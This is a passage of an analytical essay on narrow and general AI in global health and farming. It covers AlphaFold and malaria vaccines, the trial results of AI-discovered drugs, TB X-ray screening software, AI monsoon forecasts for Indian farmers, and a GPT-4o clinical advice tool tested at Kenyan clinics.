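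The best-known use of AlphaFold in malaria research concerns Pfs48/45, a protein that the parasite needs to reproduce inside the mosquito. A team at Oxford had struggled for years to get a sharp picture of it. In 2022 the team published a detailed structure, worked out by combining AlphaFold's prediction with its own X-ray data. The structure shows where the most useful antibodies attach, which helps in designing a vaccine that stops the parasite from spreading.

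Such a vaccine protects the recipient's neighbours, by making the mosquito harmless, but not the recipient. El-Moamly and El-Sweify point out that it therefore has little appeal for individuals or for Western travellers, whose demand drives much vaccine development. AlphaFold has sped up the design of a product with an even weaker market than RTS,S. It probably would not have helped much with RTS,S, because the part of the surface protein that vaccine relies on is a floppy chain with no fixed shape to predict.

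Drug companies have gone further with narrow tools, mostly for diseases of rich countries. The leading example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to search biological data for a protein worth blocking and another to design a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for safety testing. The industry normally takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

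The phase 2 trial, published in 2025, randomly assigned 71 Chinese patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 millilitres meaningful to patients.

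The result is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose, and the margins of error of the two groups overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A larger, longer trial is needed to show whether the drug slows the disease. Discovery was fast, and testing has taken most of the time so far. Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021 and published the phase 2 result more than four years later.

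### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

One promising drug is weak evidence about the method, so the success rate across many drugs is more informative. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, gives the most careful count, covering trials completed by the end of 2023.

| Trial stage | What it tests | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual rate |
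|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety, usually in healthy people | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | First signs that the drug works | 4 of 10 (40%) | About the same |

If both rates held and phase 3 went as usual, a drug entering trials would have a 9 to 18% chance of reaching the market, up from 5 to 10%. Nearly doubling the yield of drug research would be a great gain, but the phase 2 rate is based on only ten trials. With four successes in ten, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74%.

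If the pattern holds, it makes sense, because software is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs well and that don't poison it, which is what phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target affects the disease much. Choosing the right target takes biological knowledge that perhaps nobody has yet, and Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to supply it.

Later trials have shown some progress too. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in phase 3. Its designers found it using physics-based simulation and machine learning, so it counts as AI-discovered on a broad definition. Its target was already well known, and an older psoriasis drug blocks the same protein.

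For poor countries, a lower failure rate could matter more than speed. About 94% of vaccines that enter development fail, or roughly 17 attempts for every success. If choosing better candidates halved the number of attempts needed, the same charitable budget would pay for twice as many vaccines.

### General models and agents in the laboratory

General systems have begun to do parts of the virtual biologist's job. In 2025 Google asked its AI co-scientist, a team of agents built on its Gemini language model, how certain pieces of DNA end up in many different species of bacteria. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had spent about ten years on that question. Within two days, the system's top hypothesis was the one they had confirmed but not yet published, that the DNA uses tails from various viruses to get into new hosts. An earlier paper by the same group contained part of the answer,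 but the system still made the connection, which is the skill that Amodei says was missing for 25 years with CRISPR.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which a general model, GPT-5, also chose what to test. They connected it to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. The model proposed recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to propose the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, it had cut the cost of making a standard test protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method.

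This is close to the work that Collins did on R21. She compared four strains of yeast, screened many colonies of each for the ones that made the most protein, and tried one purification method after another. She remembered this work as quick, but when she looked at her old notebooks she found it had taken longer. A general model with a robotic laboratory could plausibly have done much of it in weeks.

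But both tasks gave a clear measurement within days. The search for a good version of RTS,S took a decade because researchers had to judge versions by whether people caught malaria. Faster agents help least where results come slowly, unless they find a quicker measurement that predicts those results. That would be one of the rare discoveries Amodei has in mind.

### Who pays for the trials

Testing remains expensive even when discovery is cheap. Insilico put the direct cost of discovering rentosertib at about $150,000, though *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises treating that figure with caution. Even if RTS,S had cost nothing to discover, its trials would still have cost more than $550 million.

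A company can normally recover such a sum by charging high prices in rich countries while its patent lasts, but a vaccine for a disease of the poor has no rich customers. Health spending in sub-Saharan Africa is about $73 per person a year, and GSK had promised to sell RTS,S without profit. Works in Progress describes a further difficulty, which economists call the hold-up problem. Gavi buys around 90% of Africa's vaccines, so once a company has paid for trials and factories, Gavi can press for a price that barely covers production, and because companies expect this, they don't invest.

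In the latest price cut, UNICEF and Gavi agreed a price of €5.50 a dose for RTS,S in October 2026, about 40% less than before, to take effect once an Indian manufacturer takes over production. Lower prices let more children get the vaccine now, but they also lead companies to expect a lower price for the next one.

One remedy is an advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a set amount of a future vaccine at a set price if somebody develops it. This would give companies a reason to use AI on malaria, just as it would give them a reason to do ordinary research. Without such an incentive, AI may widen the gap, because companies will use their faster tools where the profits are. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, yet GSK passed its leading vaccine candidate to a non-profit institute of the Gates Foundation for the final trials.

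### Redesigning the trials

The two malaria vaccines show how much room there is for the faster trials that Kapoor and colleagues want. R21's phase 3 trial had 4,800 children, less than a third as many as the trial of RTS,S (*Breaking the malaria barrier*). This was partly because developers could now collect data on severe malaria after approval. Severe cases are rare, so a trial has to be much bigger and more expensive to prove an effect on them (PATH, *How the first malaria vaccine cleared the way for a second*). By then, WHO had also worked out how it would judge a malaria vaccine. R21 went from first published description to WHO approval in six years (von Seidlein 2025, *Roll out and prospects of the malaria vaccine R21/Matrix-M*).

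R21 had the advantage of coming second, with a design that already had a long safety record. But some of the delay to RTS,S was avoidable even for a first vaccine. Funders could have committed money for each trial before the previous one ended. WHO could have said before phase 3 what evidence it would require, and donors could have prepared the pilots while WHO reviewed the results. Most researchers now agree that the pilots were justified, but the science didn't require taking four years to set them up. At 14,000 to 51,000 lives a year, the vaccine would have saved between 56,000 and 204,000 lives in those four years, or somewhat fewer if the factories had taken time to reach full production.

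Kapoor and colleagues also raise computer simulation, but it is harder to apply here because nobody understands immunity to malaria well enough for a simulation to replace a field trial of a new kind of vaccine. Blood tests are a more realistic shortcut. El-Moamly and El-Sweify report that in several settings, people with more antibodies against the surface protein were better protected. Regulators already accept antibody levels as evidence for each year's updated flu vaccine. If they did the same for improved versions of RTS,S and R21, developers could compare candidates within months by testing a few hundred children. The method would not work for a vaccine against another stage of the parasite until researchers learned which antibodies matter.

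## Narrow AI in use: tuberculosis X-rays and monsoon forecasts

Most drugs and vaccines designed with AI are still years from reaching patients in poor countries, but two other narrow systems are already in use there. One checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB), and the other predicts when India's monsoon rains will begin.

TB is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Cheap antibiotics cure most patients in about six months, so the harder problem is finding the people who need them. In 2019, health services diagnosed and treated 7.1 million of the estimated 10 million people who fell ill, Morton reported in *WHO recommends CAD with chest x-rays to fight tuberculosis*. WHO estimates that they still missed about 2.4 million people in 2024.

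Many people with TB have no cough, at least early on, so a clinic that waits for patients to report symptoms will diagnose them late. A chest X-ray can often show the disease sooner, and a health worker can carry a portable machine to a village or a prison. But somebody has to read the image, and radiologists are scarce in most countries where TB is common.

### How software scores an X-ray

Developers train a neural network on many thousands of chest X-rays from people whose diagnosis they know. The network then scores each new X-ray, for example from 0 to 1, with a higher score the more it resembles those of TB patients. Because the score is not a diagnosis, the TB programme picks a threshold and gives everyone who scores above it a laboratory test for the bacterium's DNA in sputum coughed up from the lungs.

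A low threshold catches more people with TB but sends many more people without it for laboratory tests. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB, and each laboratory test costs $10. The accuracy figures in this table are assumptions, though the middle row matches the minimum standard that WHO set in 2014 for this kind of test.

| Threshold | People with TB flagged | People with TB missed | People without TB flagged | Cost of laboratory tests |
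|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flags 80% with TB, clears 90% without) | 80 | 20 | 990 | $10,700 |
| Middle (flags 90%, clears 70%) | 90 | 10 | 2,970 | $30,600 |
| Low (flags 95%, clears 50%) | 95 | 5 | 4,950 | $50,450 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds ten more people with TB, at about $2,000 each in extra tests. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds only five more, at about $4,000 each. The best threshold depends on the programme's budget and what else the money could fund.

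Even at the middle threshold, only 3% of the people flagged have TB, because the disease is rare in the group screened. If the programme instead screened 10,000 people in crowded prisons, where perhaps 500 had TB, about 14% of those flagged by the same software at the same threshold would have the disease. Where the programme sends the X-ray machine can therefore matter more than the quality of the software.

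### From a flagged image to a cure

In March 2021 WHO advised that software may replace human readers when programmes screen people aged 15 and over for TB. The recommendation was conditional, WHO's weaker grade, because the certainty of the evidence was low, and WHO (2025) kept it in the same form. The original advice relied on the diagnostic accuracy of three products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), and WHO has since approved six.

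Accuracy studies show whether the software can read an X-ray, but patients benefit only if they then get treated. In a randomized trial in Blantyre, Malawi, published in 2021, Peter MacPherson and colleagues assigned 1,462 adults who had come to a clinic with a cough to ordinary care, an HIV test, or an HIV test plus a chest X-ray read by software. Within eight weeks, 5 of the 473 people in ordinary care had started TB treatment, compared with 8 of 492 who were offered the HIV test alone and 15 of 497 who were also offered the X-ray. The median wait for treatment was 11 days in ordinary care and one day with the X-ray.

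The result is promising, although the numbers are small. No group had its X-rays read by a radiologist, so the trial can't separate the software's contribution from the X-ray machine's. That distinction may not matter much for a clinic without a radiologist, since it needs both the machine and the software.

Patients can still drop out at every later step. The next table follows the 100 people with TB from the earlier example, using the middle threshold. Its rates are also assumptions, though the last is close to the treatment success rate that TB programmes report worldwide.

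| Step | Share who get through | People with TB remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the X-ray | 90% | 90 |
| Patient gives a usable sample | 90% | 81 |
| Laboratory test finds the bacterium | 85% | 69 |
| Patient starts treatment | 90% | 62 |
| Treatment succeeds | 88% | 55 |

Perfect software would flag all 100 people, raising the number cured from 55 to about 61. Keeping the same software but halving the losses at each later step would raise it to about 71. The example leaves out patients whom doctors treat despite a negative test. It also counts only people who come for screening, and software cannot help those who never do.

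Some of WHO's newer advice deals with these later steps. *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* recommends simpler DNA tests that staff can run at or near the clinic, so fewer patients should drop out of care while waiting for a result. It also recommends tongue swabs, which help people who cannot cough up sputum.

### Would better software find more TB?

Better software could save a lot of money. Perfect software would send 100 people to the laboratory instead of 3,060, and the programme could spend the almost $30,000 it saved on X-rays for more people. This would be valuable because WHO (2025) considers the shortage of cheap, accurate screening tools the biggest challenge in expanding TB screening.

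However, no software is likely to be nearly perfect, because an X-ray doesn't contain enough information. Old, healed TB leaves scars that can look like active disease, and early TB may leave no visible mark. Laboratories can also get much of the same saving without better AI by pooling sputum, which means mixing samples from several people and testing the mixture once. If the result is negative, everyone in the pool is cleared; otherwise, the laboratory tests each person separately. With pools of four, the 3,060 people flagged in the example would need only about 1,100 tests. But mixing dilutes each sample, so the test may miss some people who have few bacteria.

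Many people with an abnormal X-ray turn out to have something other than TB, such as pneumonia, heart failure or cancer. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* lists the software's inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback compared with human readers. When the panel met, it had no data on whether software could tell such diseases apart. A broader system that could do so would help patients wherever those diseases could be treated. It would need to recognise many chest diseases, but it would not need to be AGI, or even a chatbot.

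### Why farmers need to know when the rains will start

Much of India's farming depends on the monsoon, a single rainy season of about four months. Farmers who sow after the first showers may lose their seed if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when the monsoon comes three weeks late in the southern state of Telangana, farmers get 2.7 to 4.5% less rice and 6.9 to 11.5% less cotton per hectare. Farmers who knew of the delay in advance could plant less land, choose another crop or look for work in the city.

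Until recently, Indian farmers had no local forecast that came early enough for such decisions. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere. Its local forecasts of the monsoon's progress covered only the next one to three days.

A forecast must distinguish the real start of the rains from a false one to be useful to a farmer. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) defines onset as the first five-day wet spell with at least as much rain as is typical for the area, provided no ten-day dry spell follows within the next 30 days. It counts only rain that falls after the monsoon has reached Kerala, because farmers said they don't regard earlier rain as the monsoon.

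### How AI weather models differ from physics models

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between them. This takes a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns instead from decades of records of how the weather actually developed. In simplified form, it computes:

weather six hours from now = network(weather now)

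The model then uses its own output as the current weather and repeats the calculation, so a 30-day forecast takes 120 steps. Some models mix the two approaches. In Google's NeuralGCM, equations calculate the large-scale movement of air, and a neural network estimates the effects of processes too small for the boxes, such as cloud formation.

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI models and a leading European physics model on past monsoons. In the main farming region, most of the models predicted the monsoon's onset up to 15 days ahead with an error about two days smaller than that of a forecast using the historical average date. Beyond 15 days, most did no better than the average date, though a few still did somewhat better up to about three weeks ahead.

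The physics model was one of those few. *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, reports that the two AI models India chose "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models". This claim goes beyond the results of Masiwal and colleagues, who found that no model was best on every measure and that there were too few past seasons to rank the models.

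The clearer advantage of the AI models was cost. Once trained, many of them can run on a desktop computer, which matters most for countries that could never afford the older technology. According to Masiwal and colleagues, next-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been less accurate than week-ahead forecasts in rich ones. The AI models are also fast enough to produce forecasts for decades of past seasons, so the researchers could test them on the monsoons of 1965 to 1978, which were not in the training data.

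### What the AI models could not do alone

Aitken and colleagues compared the AI forecasts with what a sensible farmer would already expect. Around 18 degrees north, for example, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who is still waiting on 26 June knows that they haven't started yet, which happens in only about 21% of years. The chance that they will start in the coming week is therefore:

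9% ÷ 21% ≈ 42%

Aitken and colleagues built this reasoning into a statistical model that needs only a calendar and old rainfall records. The AI models alone could not reliably beat it at forecasting more than a week ahead. The rains also came less often than the AI models' percentages implied, so a farmer who trusted those forecasts could have ended up worse off than one who ignored them.

The researchers therefore combined NeuralGCM, a European AI model called AIFS and the statistical model, which used 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. They gave each model more weight at the forecast ranges where it was most reliable. One week ahead, the combined forecast had about 15% less error than the statistical model alone, and it kept a small advantage up to four weeks ahead.

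### The forecasts of 2025

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent these forecasts by text message, in five languages, to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The ministry already had the farmers' phone numbers and a system for messaging them. The non-profit Precision Development helped design the messages and tested them with farmers, as it describes in *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025). The messages gave probabilities because the ministry could not know each farmer's circumstances. A farmer with a second income might accept a 30% chance of a false start, but a family that would go hungry if the crop failed might not.

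The season was a good test of the forecasts. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and many people expected early rain everywhere. Five days later the monsoon stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts had predicted the pause, and they were about 20% more accurate that year than the historical average.

Delivery was less successful. The forecasts covered 28 areas, each about 200 kilometres across, and in seven of them the rains had started before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues report that in another five, a message went out one to three days after the rains started. Sending the first messages earlier would probably have helped farmers in these areas more than a better model would have.

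Nobody has yet measured how much the 2025 forecasts benefited farmers. In phone surveys in two states, 31 to 52% of farmers told the government they had adjusted their planting, but the surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their planting every year. Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who helps lead the Chicago project, said the forecasts had probably generated more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spent. This is an expectation, but it is less extreme than it sounds, because if it cost 10 cents to reach each farmer, an average gain of $10 would be enough.

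### The Telangana trial

The best evidence on the value of an early forecast comes from a randomized trial that Burlig and colleagues ran in Telangana in 2022. They chose 250 villages and surveyed about five farmers in each. Households in 100 villages received a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon was due, households in 50 were offered crop insurance, and the rest received neither. The forecast was that the monsoon would probably begin between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell and then continuous rain after 29 June.

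Before they heard the forecast, farmers differed by up to four weeks on when they expected the rains to come. The forecast was for an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The researchers therefore predicted that the two groups would react in opposite ways.

According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers who got bad news from a monsoon forecast planted 22% less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Those who got good news planted 21% more and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers who had expected an average year carried on as before. This is strong evidence that farmers understood and believed the forecast.

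The evidence that the forecast made farmers better off is weaker. Food consumption rose by 7%, or about one dollar per person a month, and an index of overall welfare rose slightly, but both results were only just statistically significant. Effects on farm profits were unclear, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. An earlier version of the study, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), examined consumption separately for farmers who got good news and those who got bad news, and found only small changes that could have been due to chance.

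Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits are the wrong measure. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy hardy seed that yields less. If the dry spell doesn't come, she earns less than her neighbours, even though her decision was sensible. They prefer to measure whether farmers change their decisions, since farmers who understand a forecast will act on it only if they expect to gain. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the forecast is as reliable as farmers think. In tests on past seasons, the forecast was right about 73% of the time. It was also right in 2022, the only year of the trial, so the trial can't show how much harm a wrong forecast would do.

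The trial did not test modern AI weather models either. Its forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, which uses a statistical method to detect the tipping point at which a region's atmosphere switches to its monsoon state. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank claim that AI-powered forecasts saved small farmers there up to $560. If that figure comes from this trial, as seems likely, it is evidence for the value of forecasts in general. Since then, AI has helped extend such forecasts to many more places at low cost.

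### The dry season of 2026

For 2026, India moved the forecasts to its own institutions. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* describes a plan to add physics models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology to the AI system. The IMD launched the new version in May. It covers 3,196 district subdivisions called blocks, mostly in areas that depend on rain, and every Wednesday it issues a forecast for up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). In Telangana, farmers can get the forecast on WhatsApp as text, pictures or voice notes, so those who can't read can still use it (Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*).

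The IMD predicted that the 2026 monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error had ended (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Monsoon*). In June the rains stalled, leaving rainfall 38% below normal nationally and 62% below in central India (Sangomla, 2026, *India’s monsoon has hit a pause*). By the end of July the national shortfall had narrowed to 13% (Sharma, 2026, *Skymet Downgrades Monsoon 2026 Forecast to Drought (-15% of LPA)*).

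The Kerala date comes from a separate forecast, so this miss is weak evidence about the new local ones. But the season showed that a farmer can do little with an onset forecast alone. Saha and colleagues describe small farmers who had little irrigation, were running out of time to sow, and had poor local advice about what to do next. A forecast of late rain is most useful to a farmer who can then buy a faster-growing variety or afford to wait.

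### Would a more general system help farmers more?

The monsoon system gave farmers a local forecast several weeks ahead, which they had lacked. A more capable AI, working as a researcher, could probably improve it. Masiwal and colleagues point out that today's AI weather models omit or poorly represent several influences on the monsoon, including distant ocean temperatures, snow cover and soil conditions. But Amodei lists chaotic systems among the limits on intelligence, and the weather is one of them. Small errors in today's measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. Nobody knows how much further ahead a better model could forecast.

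The case for a general model is stronger when it helps farmers decide what to do with a forecast. The ministry sends everyone in an area the same probabilities because it doesn't know who has a well, a debt or a job in town. A language model could collect these details from each farmer and explain, by voice and in her own language, what a 40% chance of rain next week means for her. The Indian government already runs a voice chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, that answers farmers' questions about its aid schemes, and a similar service could work through an ordinary phone call. The general model would be used as a tool and would still depend on the narrow system for the forecast. It would also need testing, because a family could lose its harvest by following bad advice about when to sow.

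## A general language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of 16 low-cost private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a general model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to advise clinicians on individual cases. The tool, called AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes while the patient is still in the room.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship and treats everything from coughs to heart disease. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In low- and middle-income countries, about 60% of the people who die of treatable conditions had already reached the health system, so better decisions in existing clinics could save many lives.

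### How AI Consult works

The officer types the patient's complaint, examination, tests, diagnosis and treatment into an electronic record. Each time the officer leaves one of these fields, the software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The software also sends instructions, a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of good answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average within three seconds.

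Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a warning for the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the plan unchanged.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The general model raised the alert without anyone having to program a rule for that combination of symptoms, which is its advantage in a clinic where patients may come in with any condition.

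Penda first tried a narrow tool, building decision trees for some common conditions into its records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, alongside other efforts to improve care, the share of treatment that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the decision trees covered few of the situations that officers met. An early version of AI Consult in 2024 covered far more, but officers had to click a button for advice and did so in only about 60% of visits; the current version runs automatically.

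### The study of nearly 40,000 visits

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. It also ran the software in the background for the other half, recording the alerts they would have received but not displaying them. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

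| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is a useful improvement, but many errors remained.

Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and the graders may count an error if an officer examines a child's ears but doesn't write it down. Two doctors who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

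In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* warned against celebrating the results too early.

### The randomized trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the research.

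The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the callers nor the doctors knew which officers had used the tool.

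Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure, meaning the share of patients whose treatment failed divided by the share whose treatment didn't, were 23% lower with the tool (an odds ratio of 0.77).

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
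|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Better-rated diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better-rated treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

The trial does not show that AI Consult helped patients, because the interval for treatment failure includes 1. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The officers' notes and treatment plans did improve, as in the earlier study.

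The model cost about 4 US cents per patient. Officers who used it also prescribed about 15 cents less in antibiotics per patient, which more than covered that fee, though not the cost of computers, the record system or training. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, as the researchers' best estimate suggests, the model's fee would come to $8 per failure prevented, and even a much smaller benefit would be well worth the fee.

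### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. These results probably differ because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it.

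This can reverse a result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tool cuts treatment failures by a quarter in each of two clinics, but most of the patients who get it attend the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. When the clinics are combined, patients who got the tool could then have a higher failure rate than those who didn't.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 84 of 2,800 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
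| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool helps in both clinics but seems to do harm overall. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic, so the adjusted estimate better measures AI Consult's effect, though it rests on only 196 failures. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

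### How large a trial would have to be

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a senior member of the team who works at the health charity PATH, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The formula given earlier for malaria vaccine trials shows why the number is so large. The totals below cover both groups and include an extra 50%, which Agweyu and colleagues added because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

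| Fall in treatment failure | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | About 7,000 |
| 2% to 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| 2% to 1.75% | About 138,000 |

Halving the effect a trial needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. About 32,000 patients would probably be enough if the tool works as well as the adjusted estimate suggests. Mateen's figure fits an effect about half that size. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more to patients but are even rarer, and Agweyu and colleagues calculate that detecting a modest change in them would also take more than 100,000 patients.

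### Good advice that officers did not follow

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in all. They rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and were neutral about the rest.

The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The doctors thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases, though officers may have had good reasons that they didn't record in the notes.

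Korom and colleagues found several reasons officers don't act on alerts. Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had already left for the pharmacy. Others had told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to change the plan. Officers also complained that there were too many alerts, that recommendations changed, and that some suggestions did not suit a clinic with few resources. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

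Patients' wishes may matter too. After visits in which the graders thought the medicines were inappropriate, 7.9% of patients later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% after visits with only appropriate medicines. Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with a drug they don't need, and a private clinic wants them to come back.

How Penda managed the tool made a large difference. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then kept the same language model but made the software faster, appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew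 from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

### What a stronger model could change

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and was well behind the best models by the time the trial's results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and call their result a "temporal benchmark". Penda can replace the model without rebuilding AI Consult, so it is reasonable to ask how much a newer one would help.

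Better advice on the red alerts would add little by itself. Suppose officers fully follow 19.5% of alerts whether the advice is good or bad. Of 1,000 alerts, they would fully follow about 179 that gave good advice. That number would rise to 195 if all the advice were good, and to 358 if the advice stayed the same but officers followed it twice as often. Officers might also follow a better model's advice more often if it raised fewer false alarms and suggested drugs the clinic has in stock.

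A stronger model could catch more of the errors that GPT-4o missed. In the 2025 study, graders found treatment errors in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final rating for treatment was green. Some of these may have been matters of opinion, but others were clear, including one case where the tool failed to warn about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A stronger model would also need to be fast. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since models that reason at length before answering were too slow for a busy clinic.

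But a model can't use information the officer hasn't written down. Many patients in primary care also have illnesses that get better without treatment. Alastair Denniston, another member of the trial team, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. With failure rates of about 2%, a perfect adviser could prevent at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and probably far fewer.

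A correct diagnosis does not guarantee treatment either. In the trial, fewer than a quarter of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, with or without AI Consult. Some may have needed a second reading first. Still, the figure suggests that a tool that found more cases would not automatically get more people treated.

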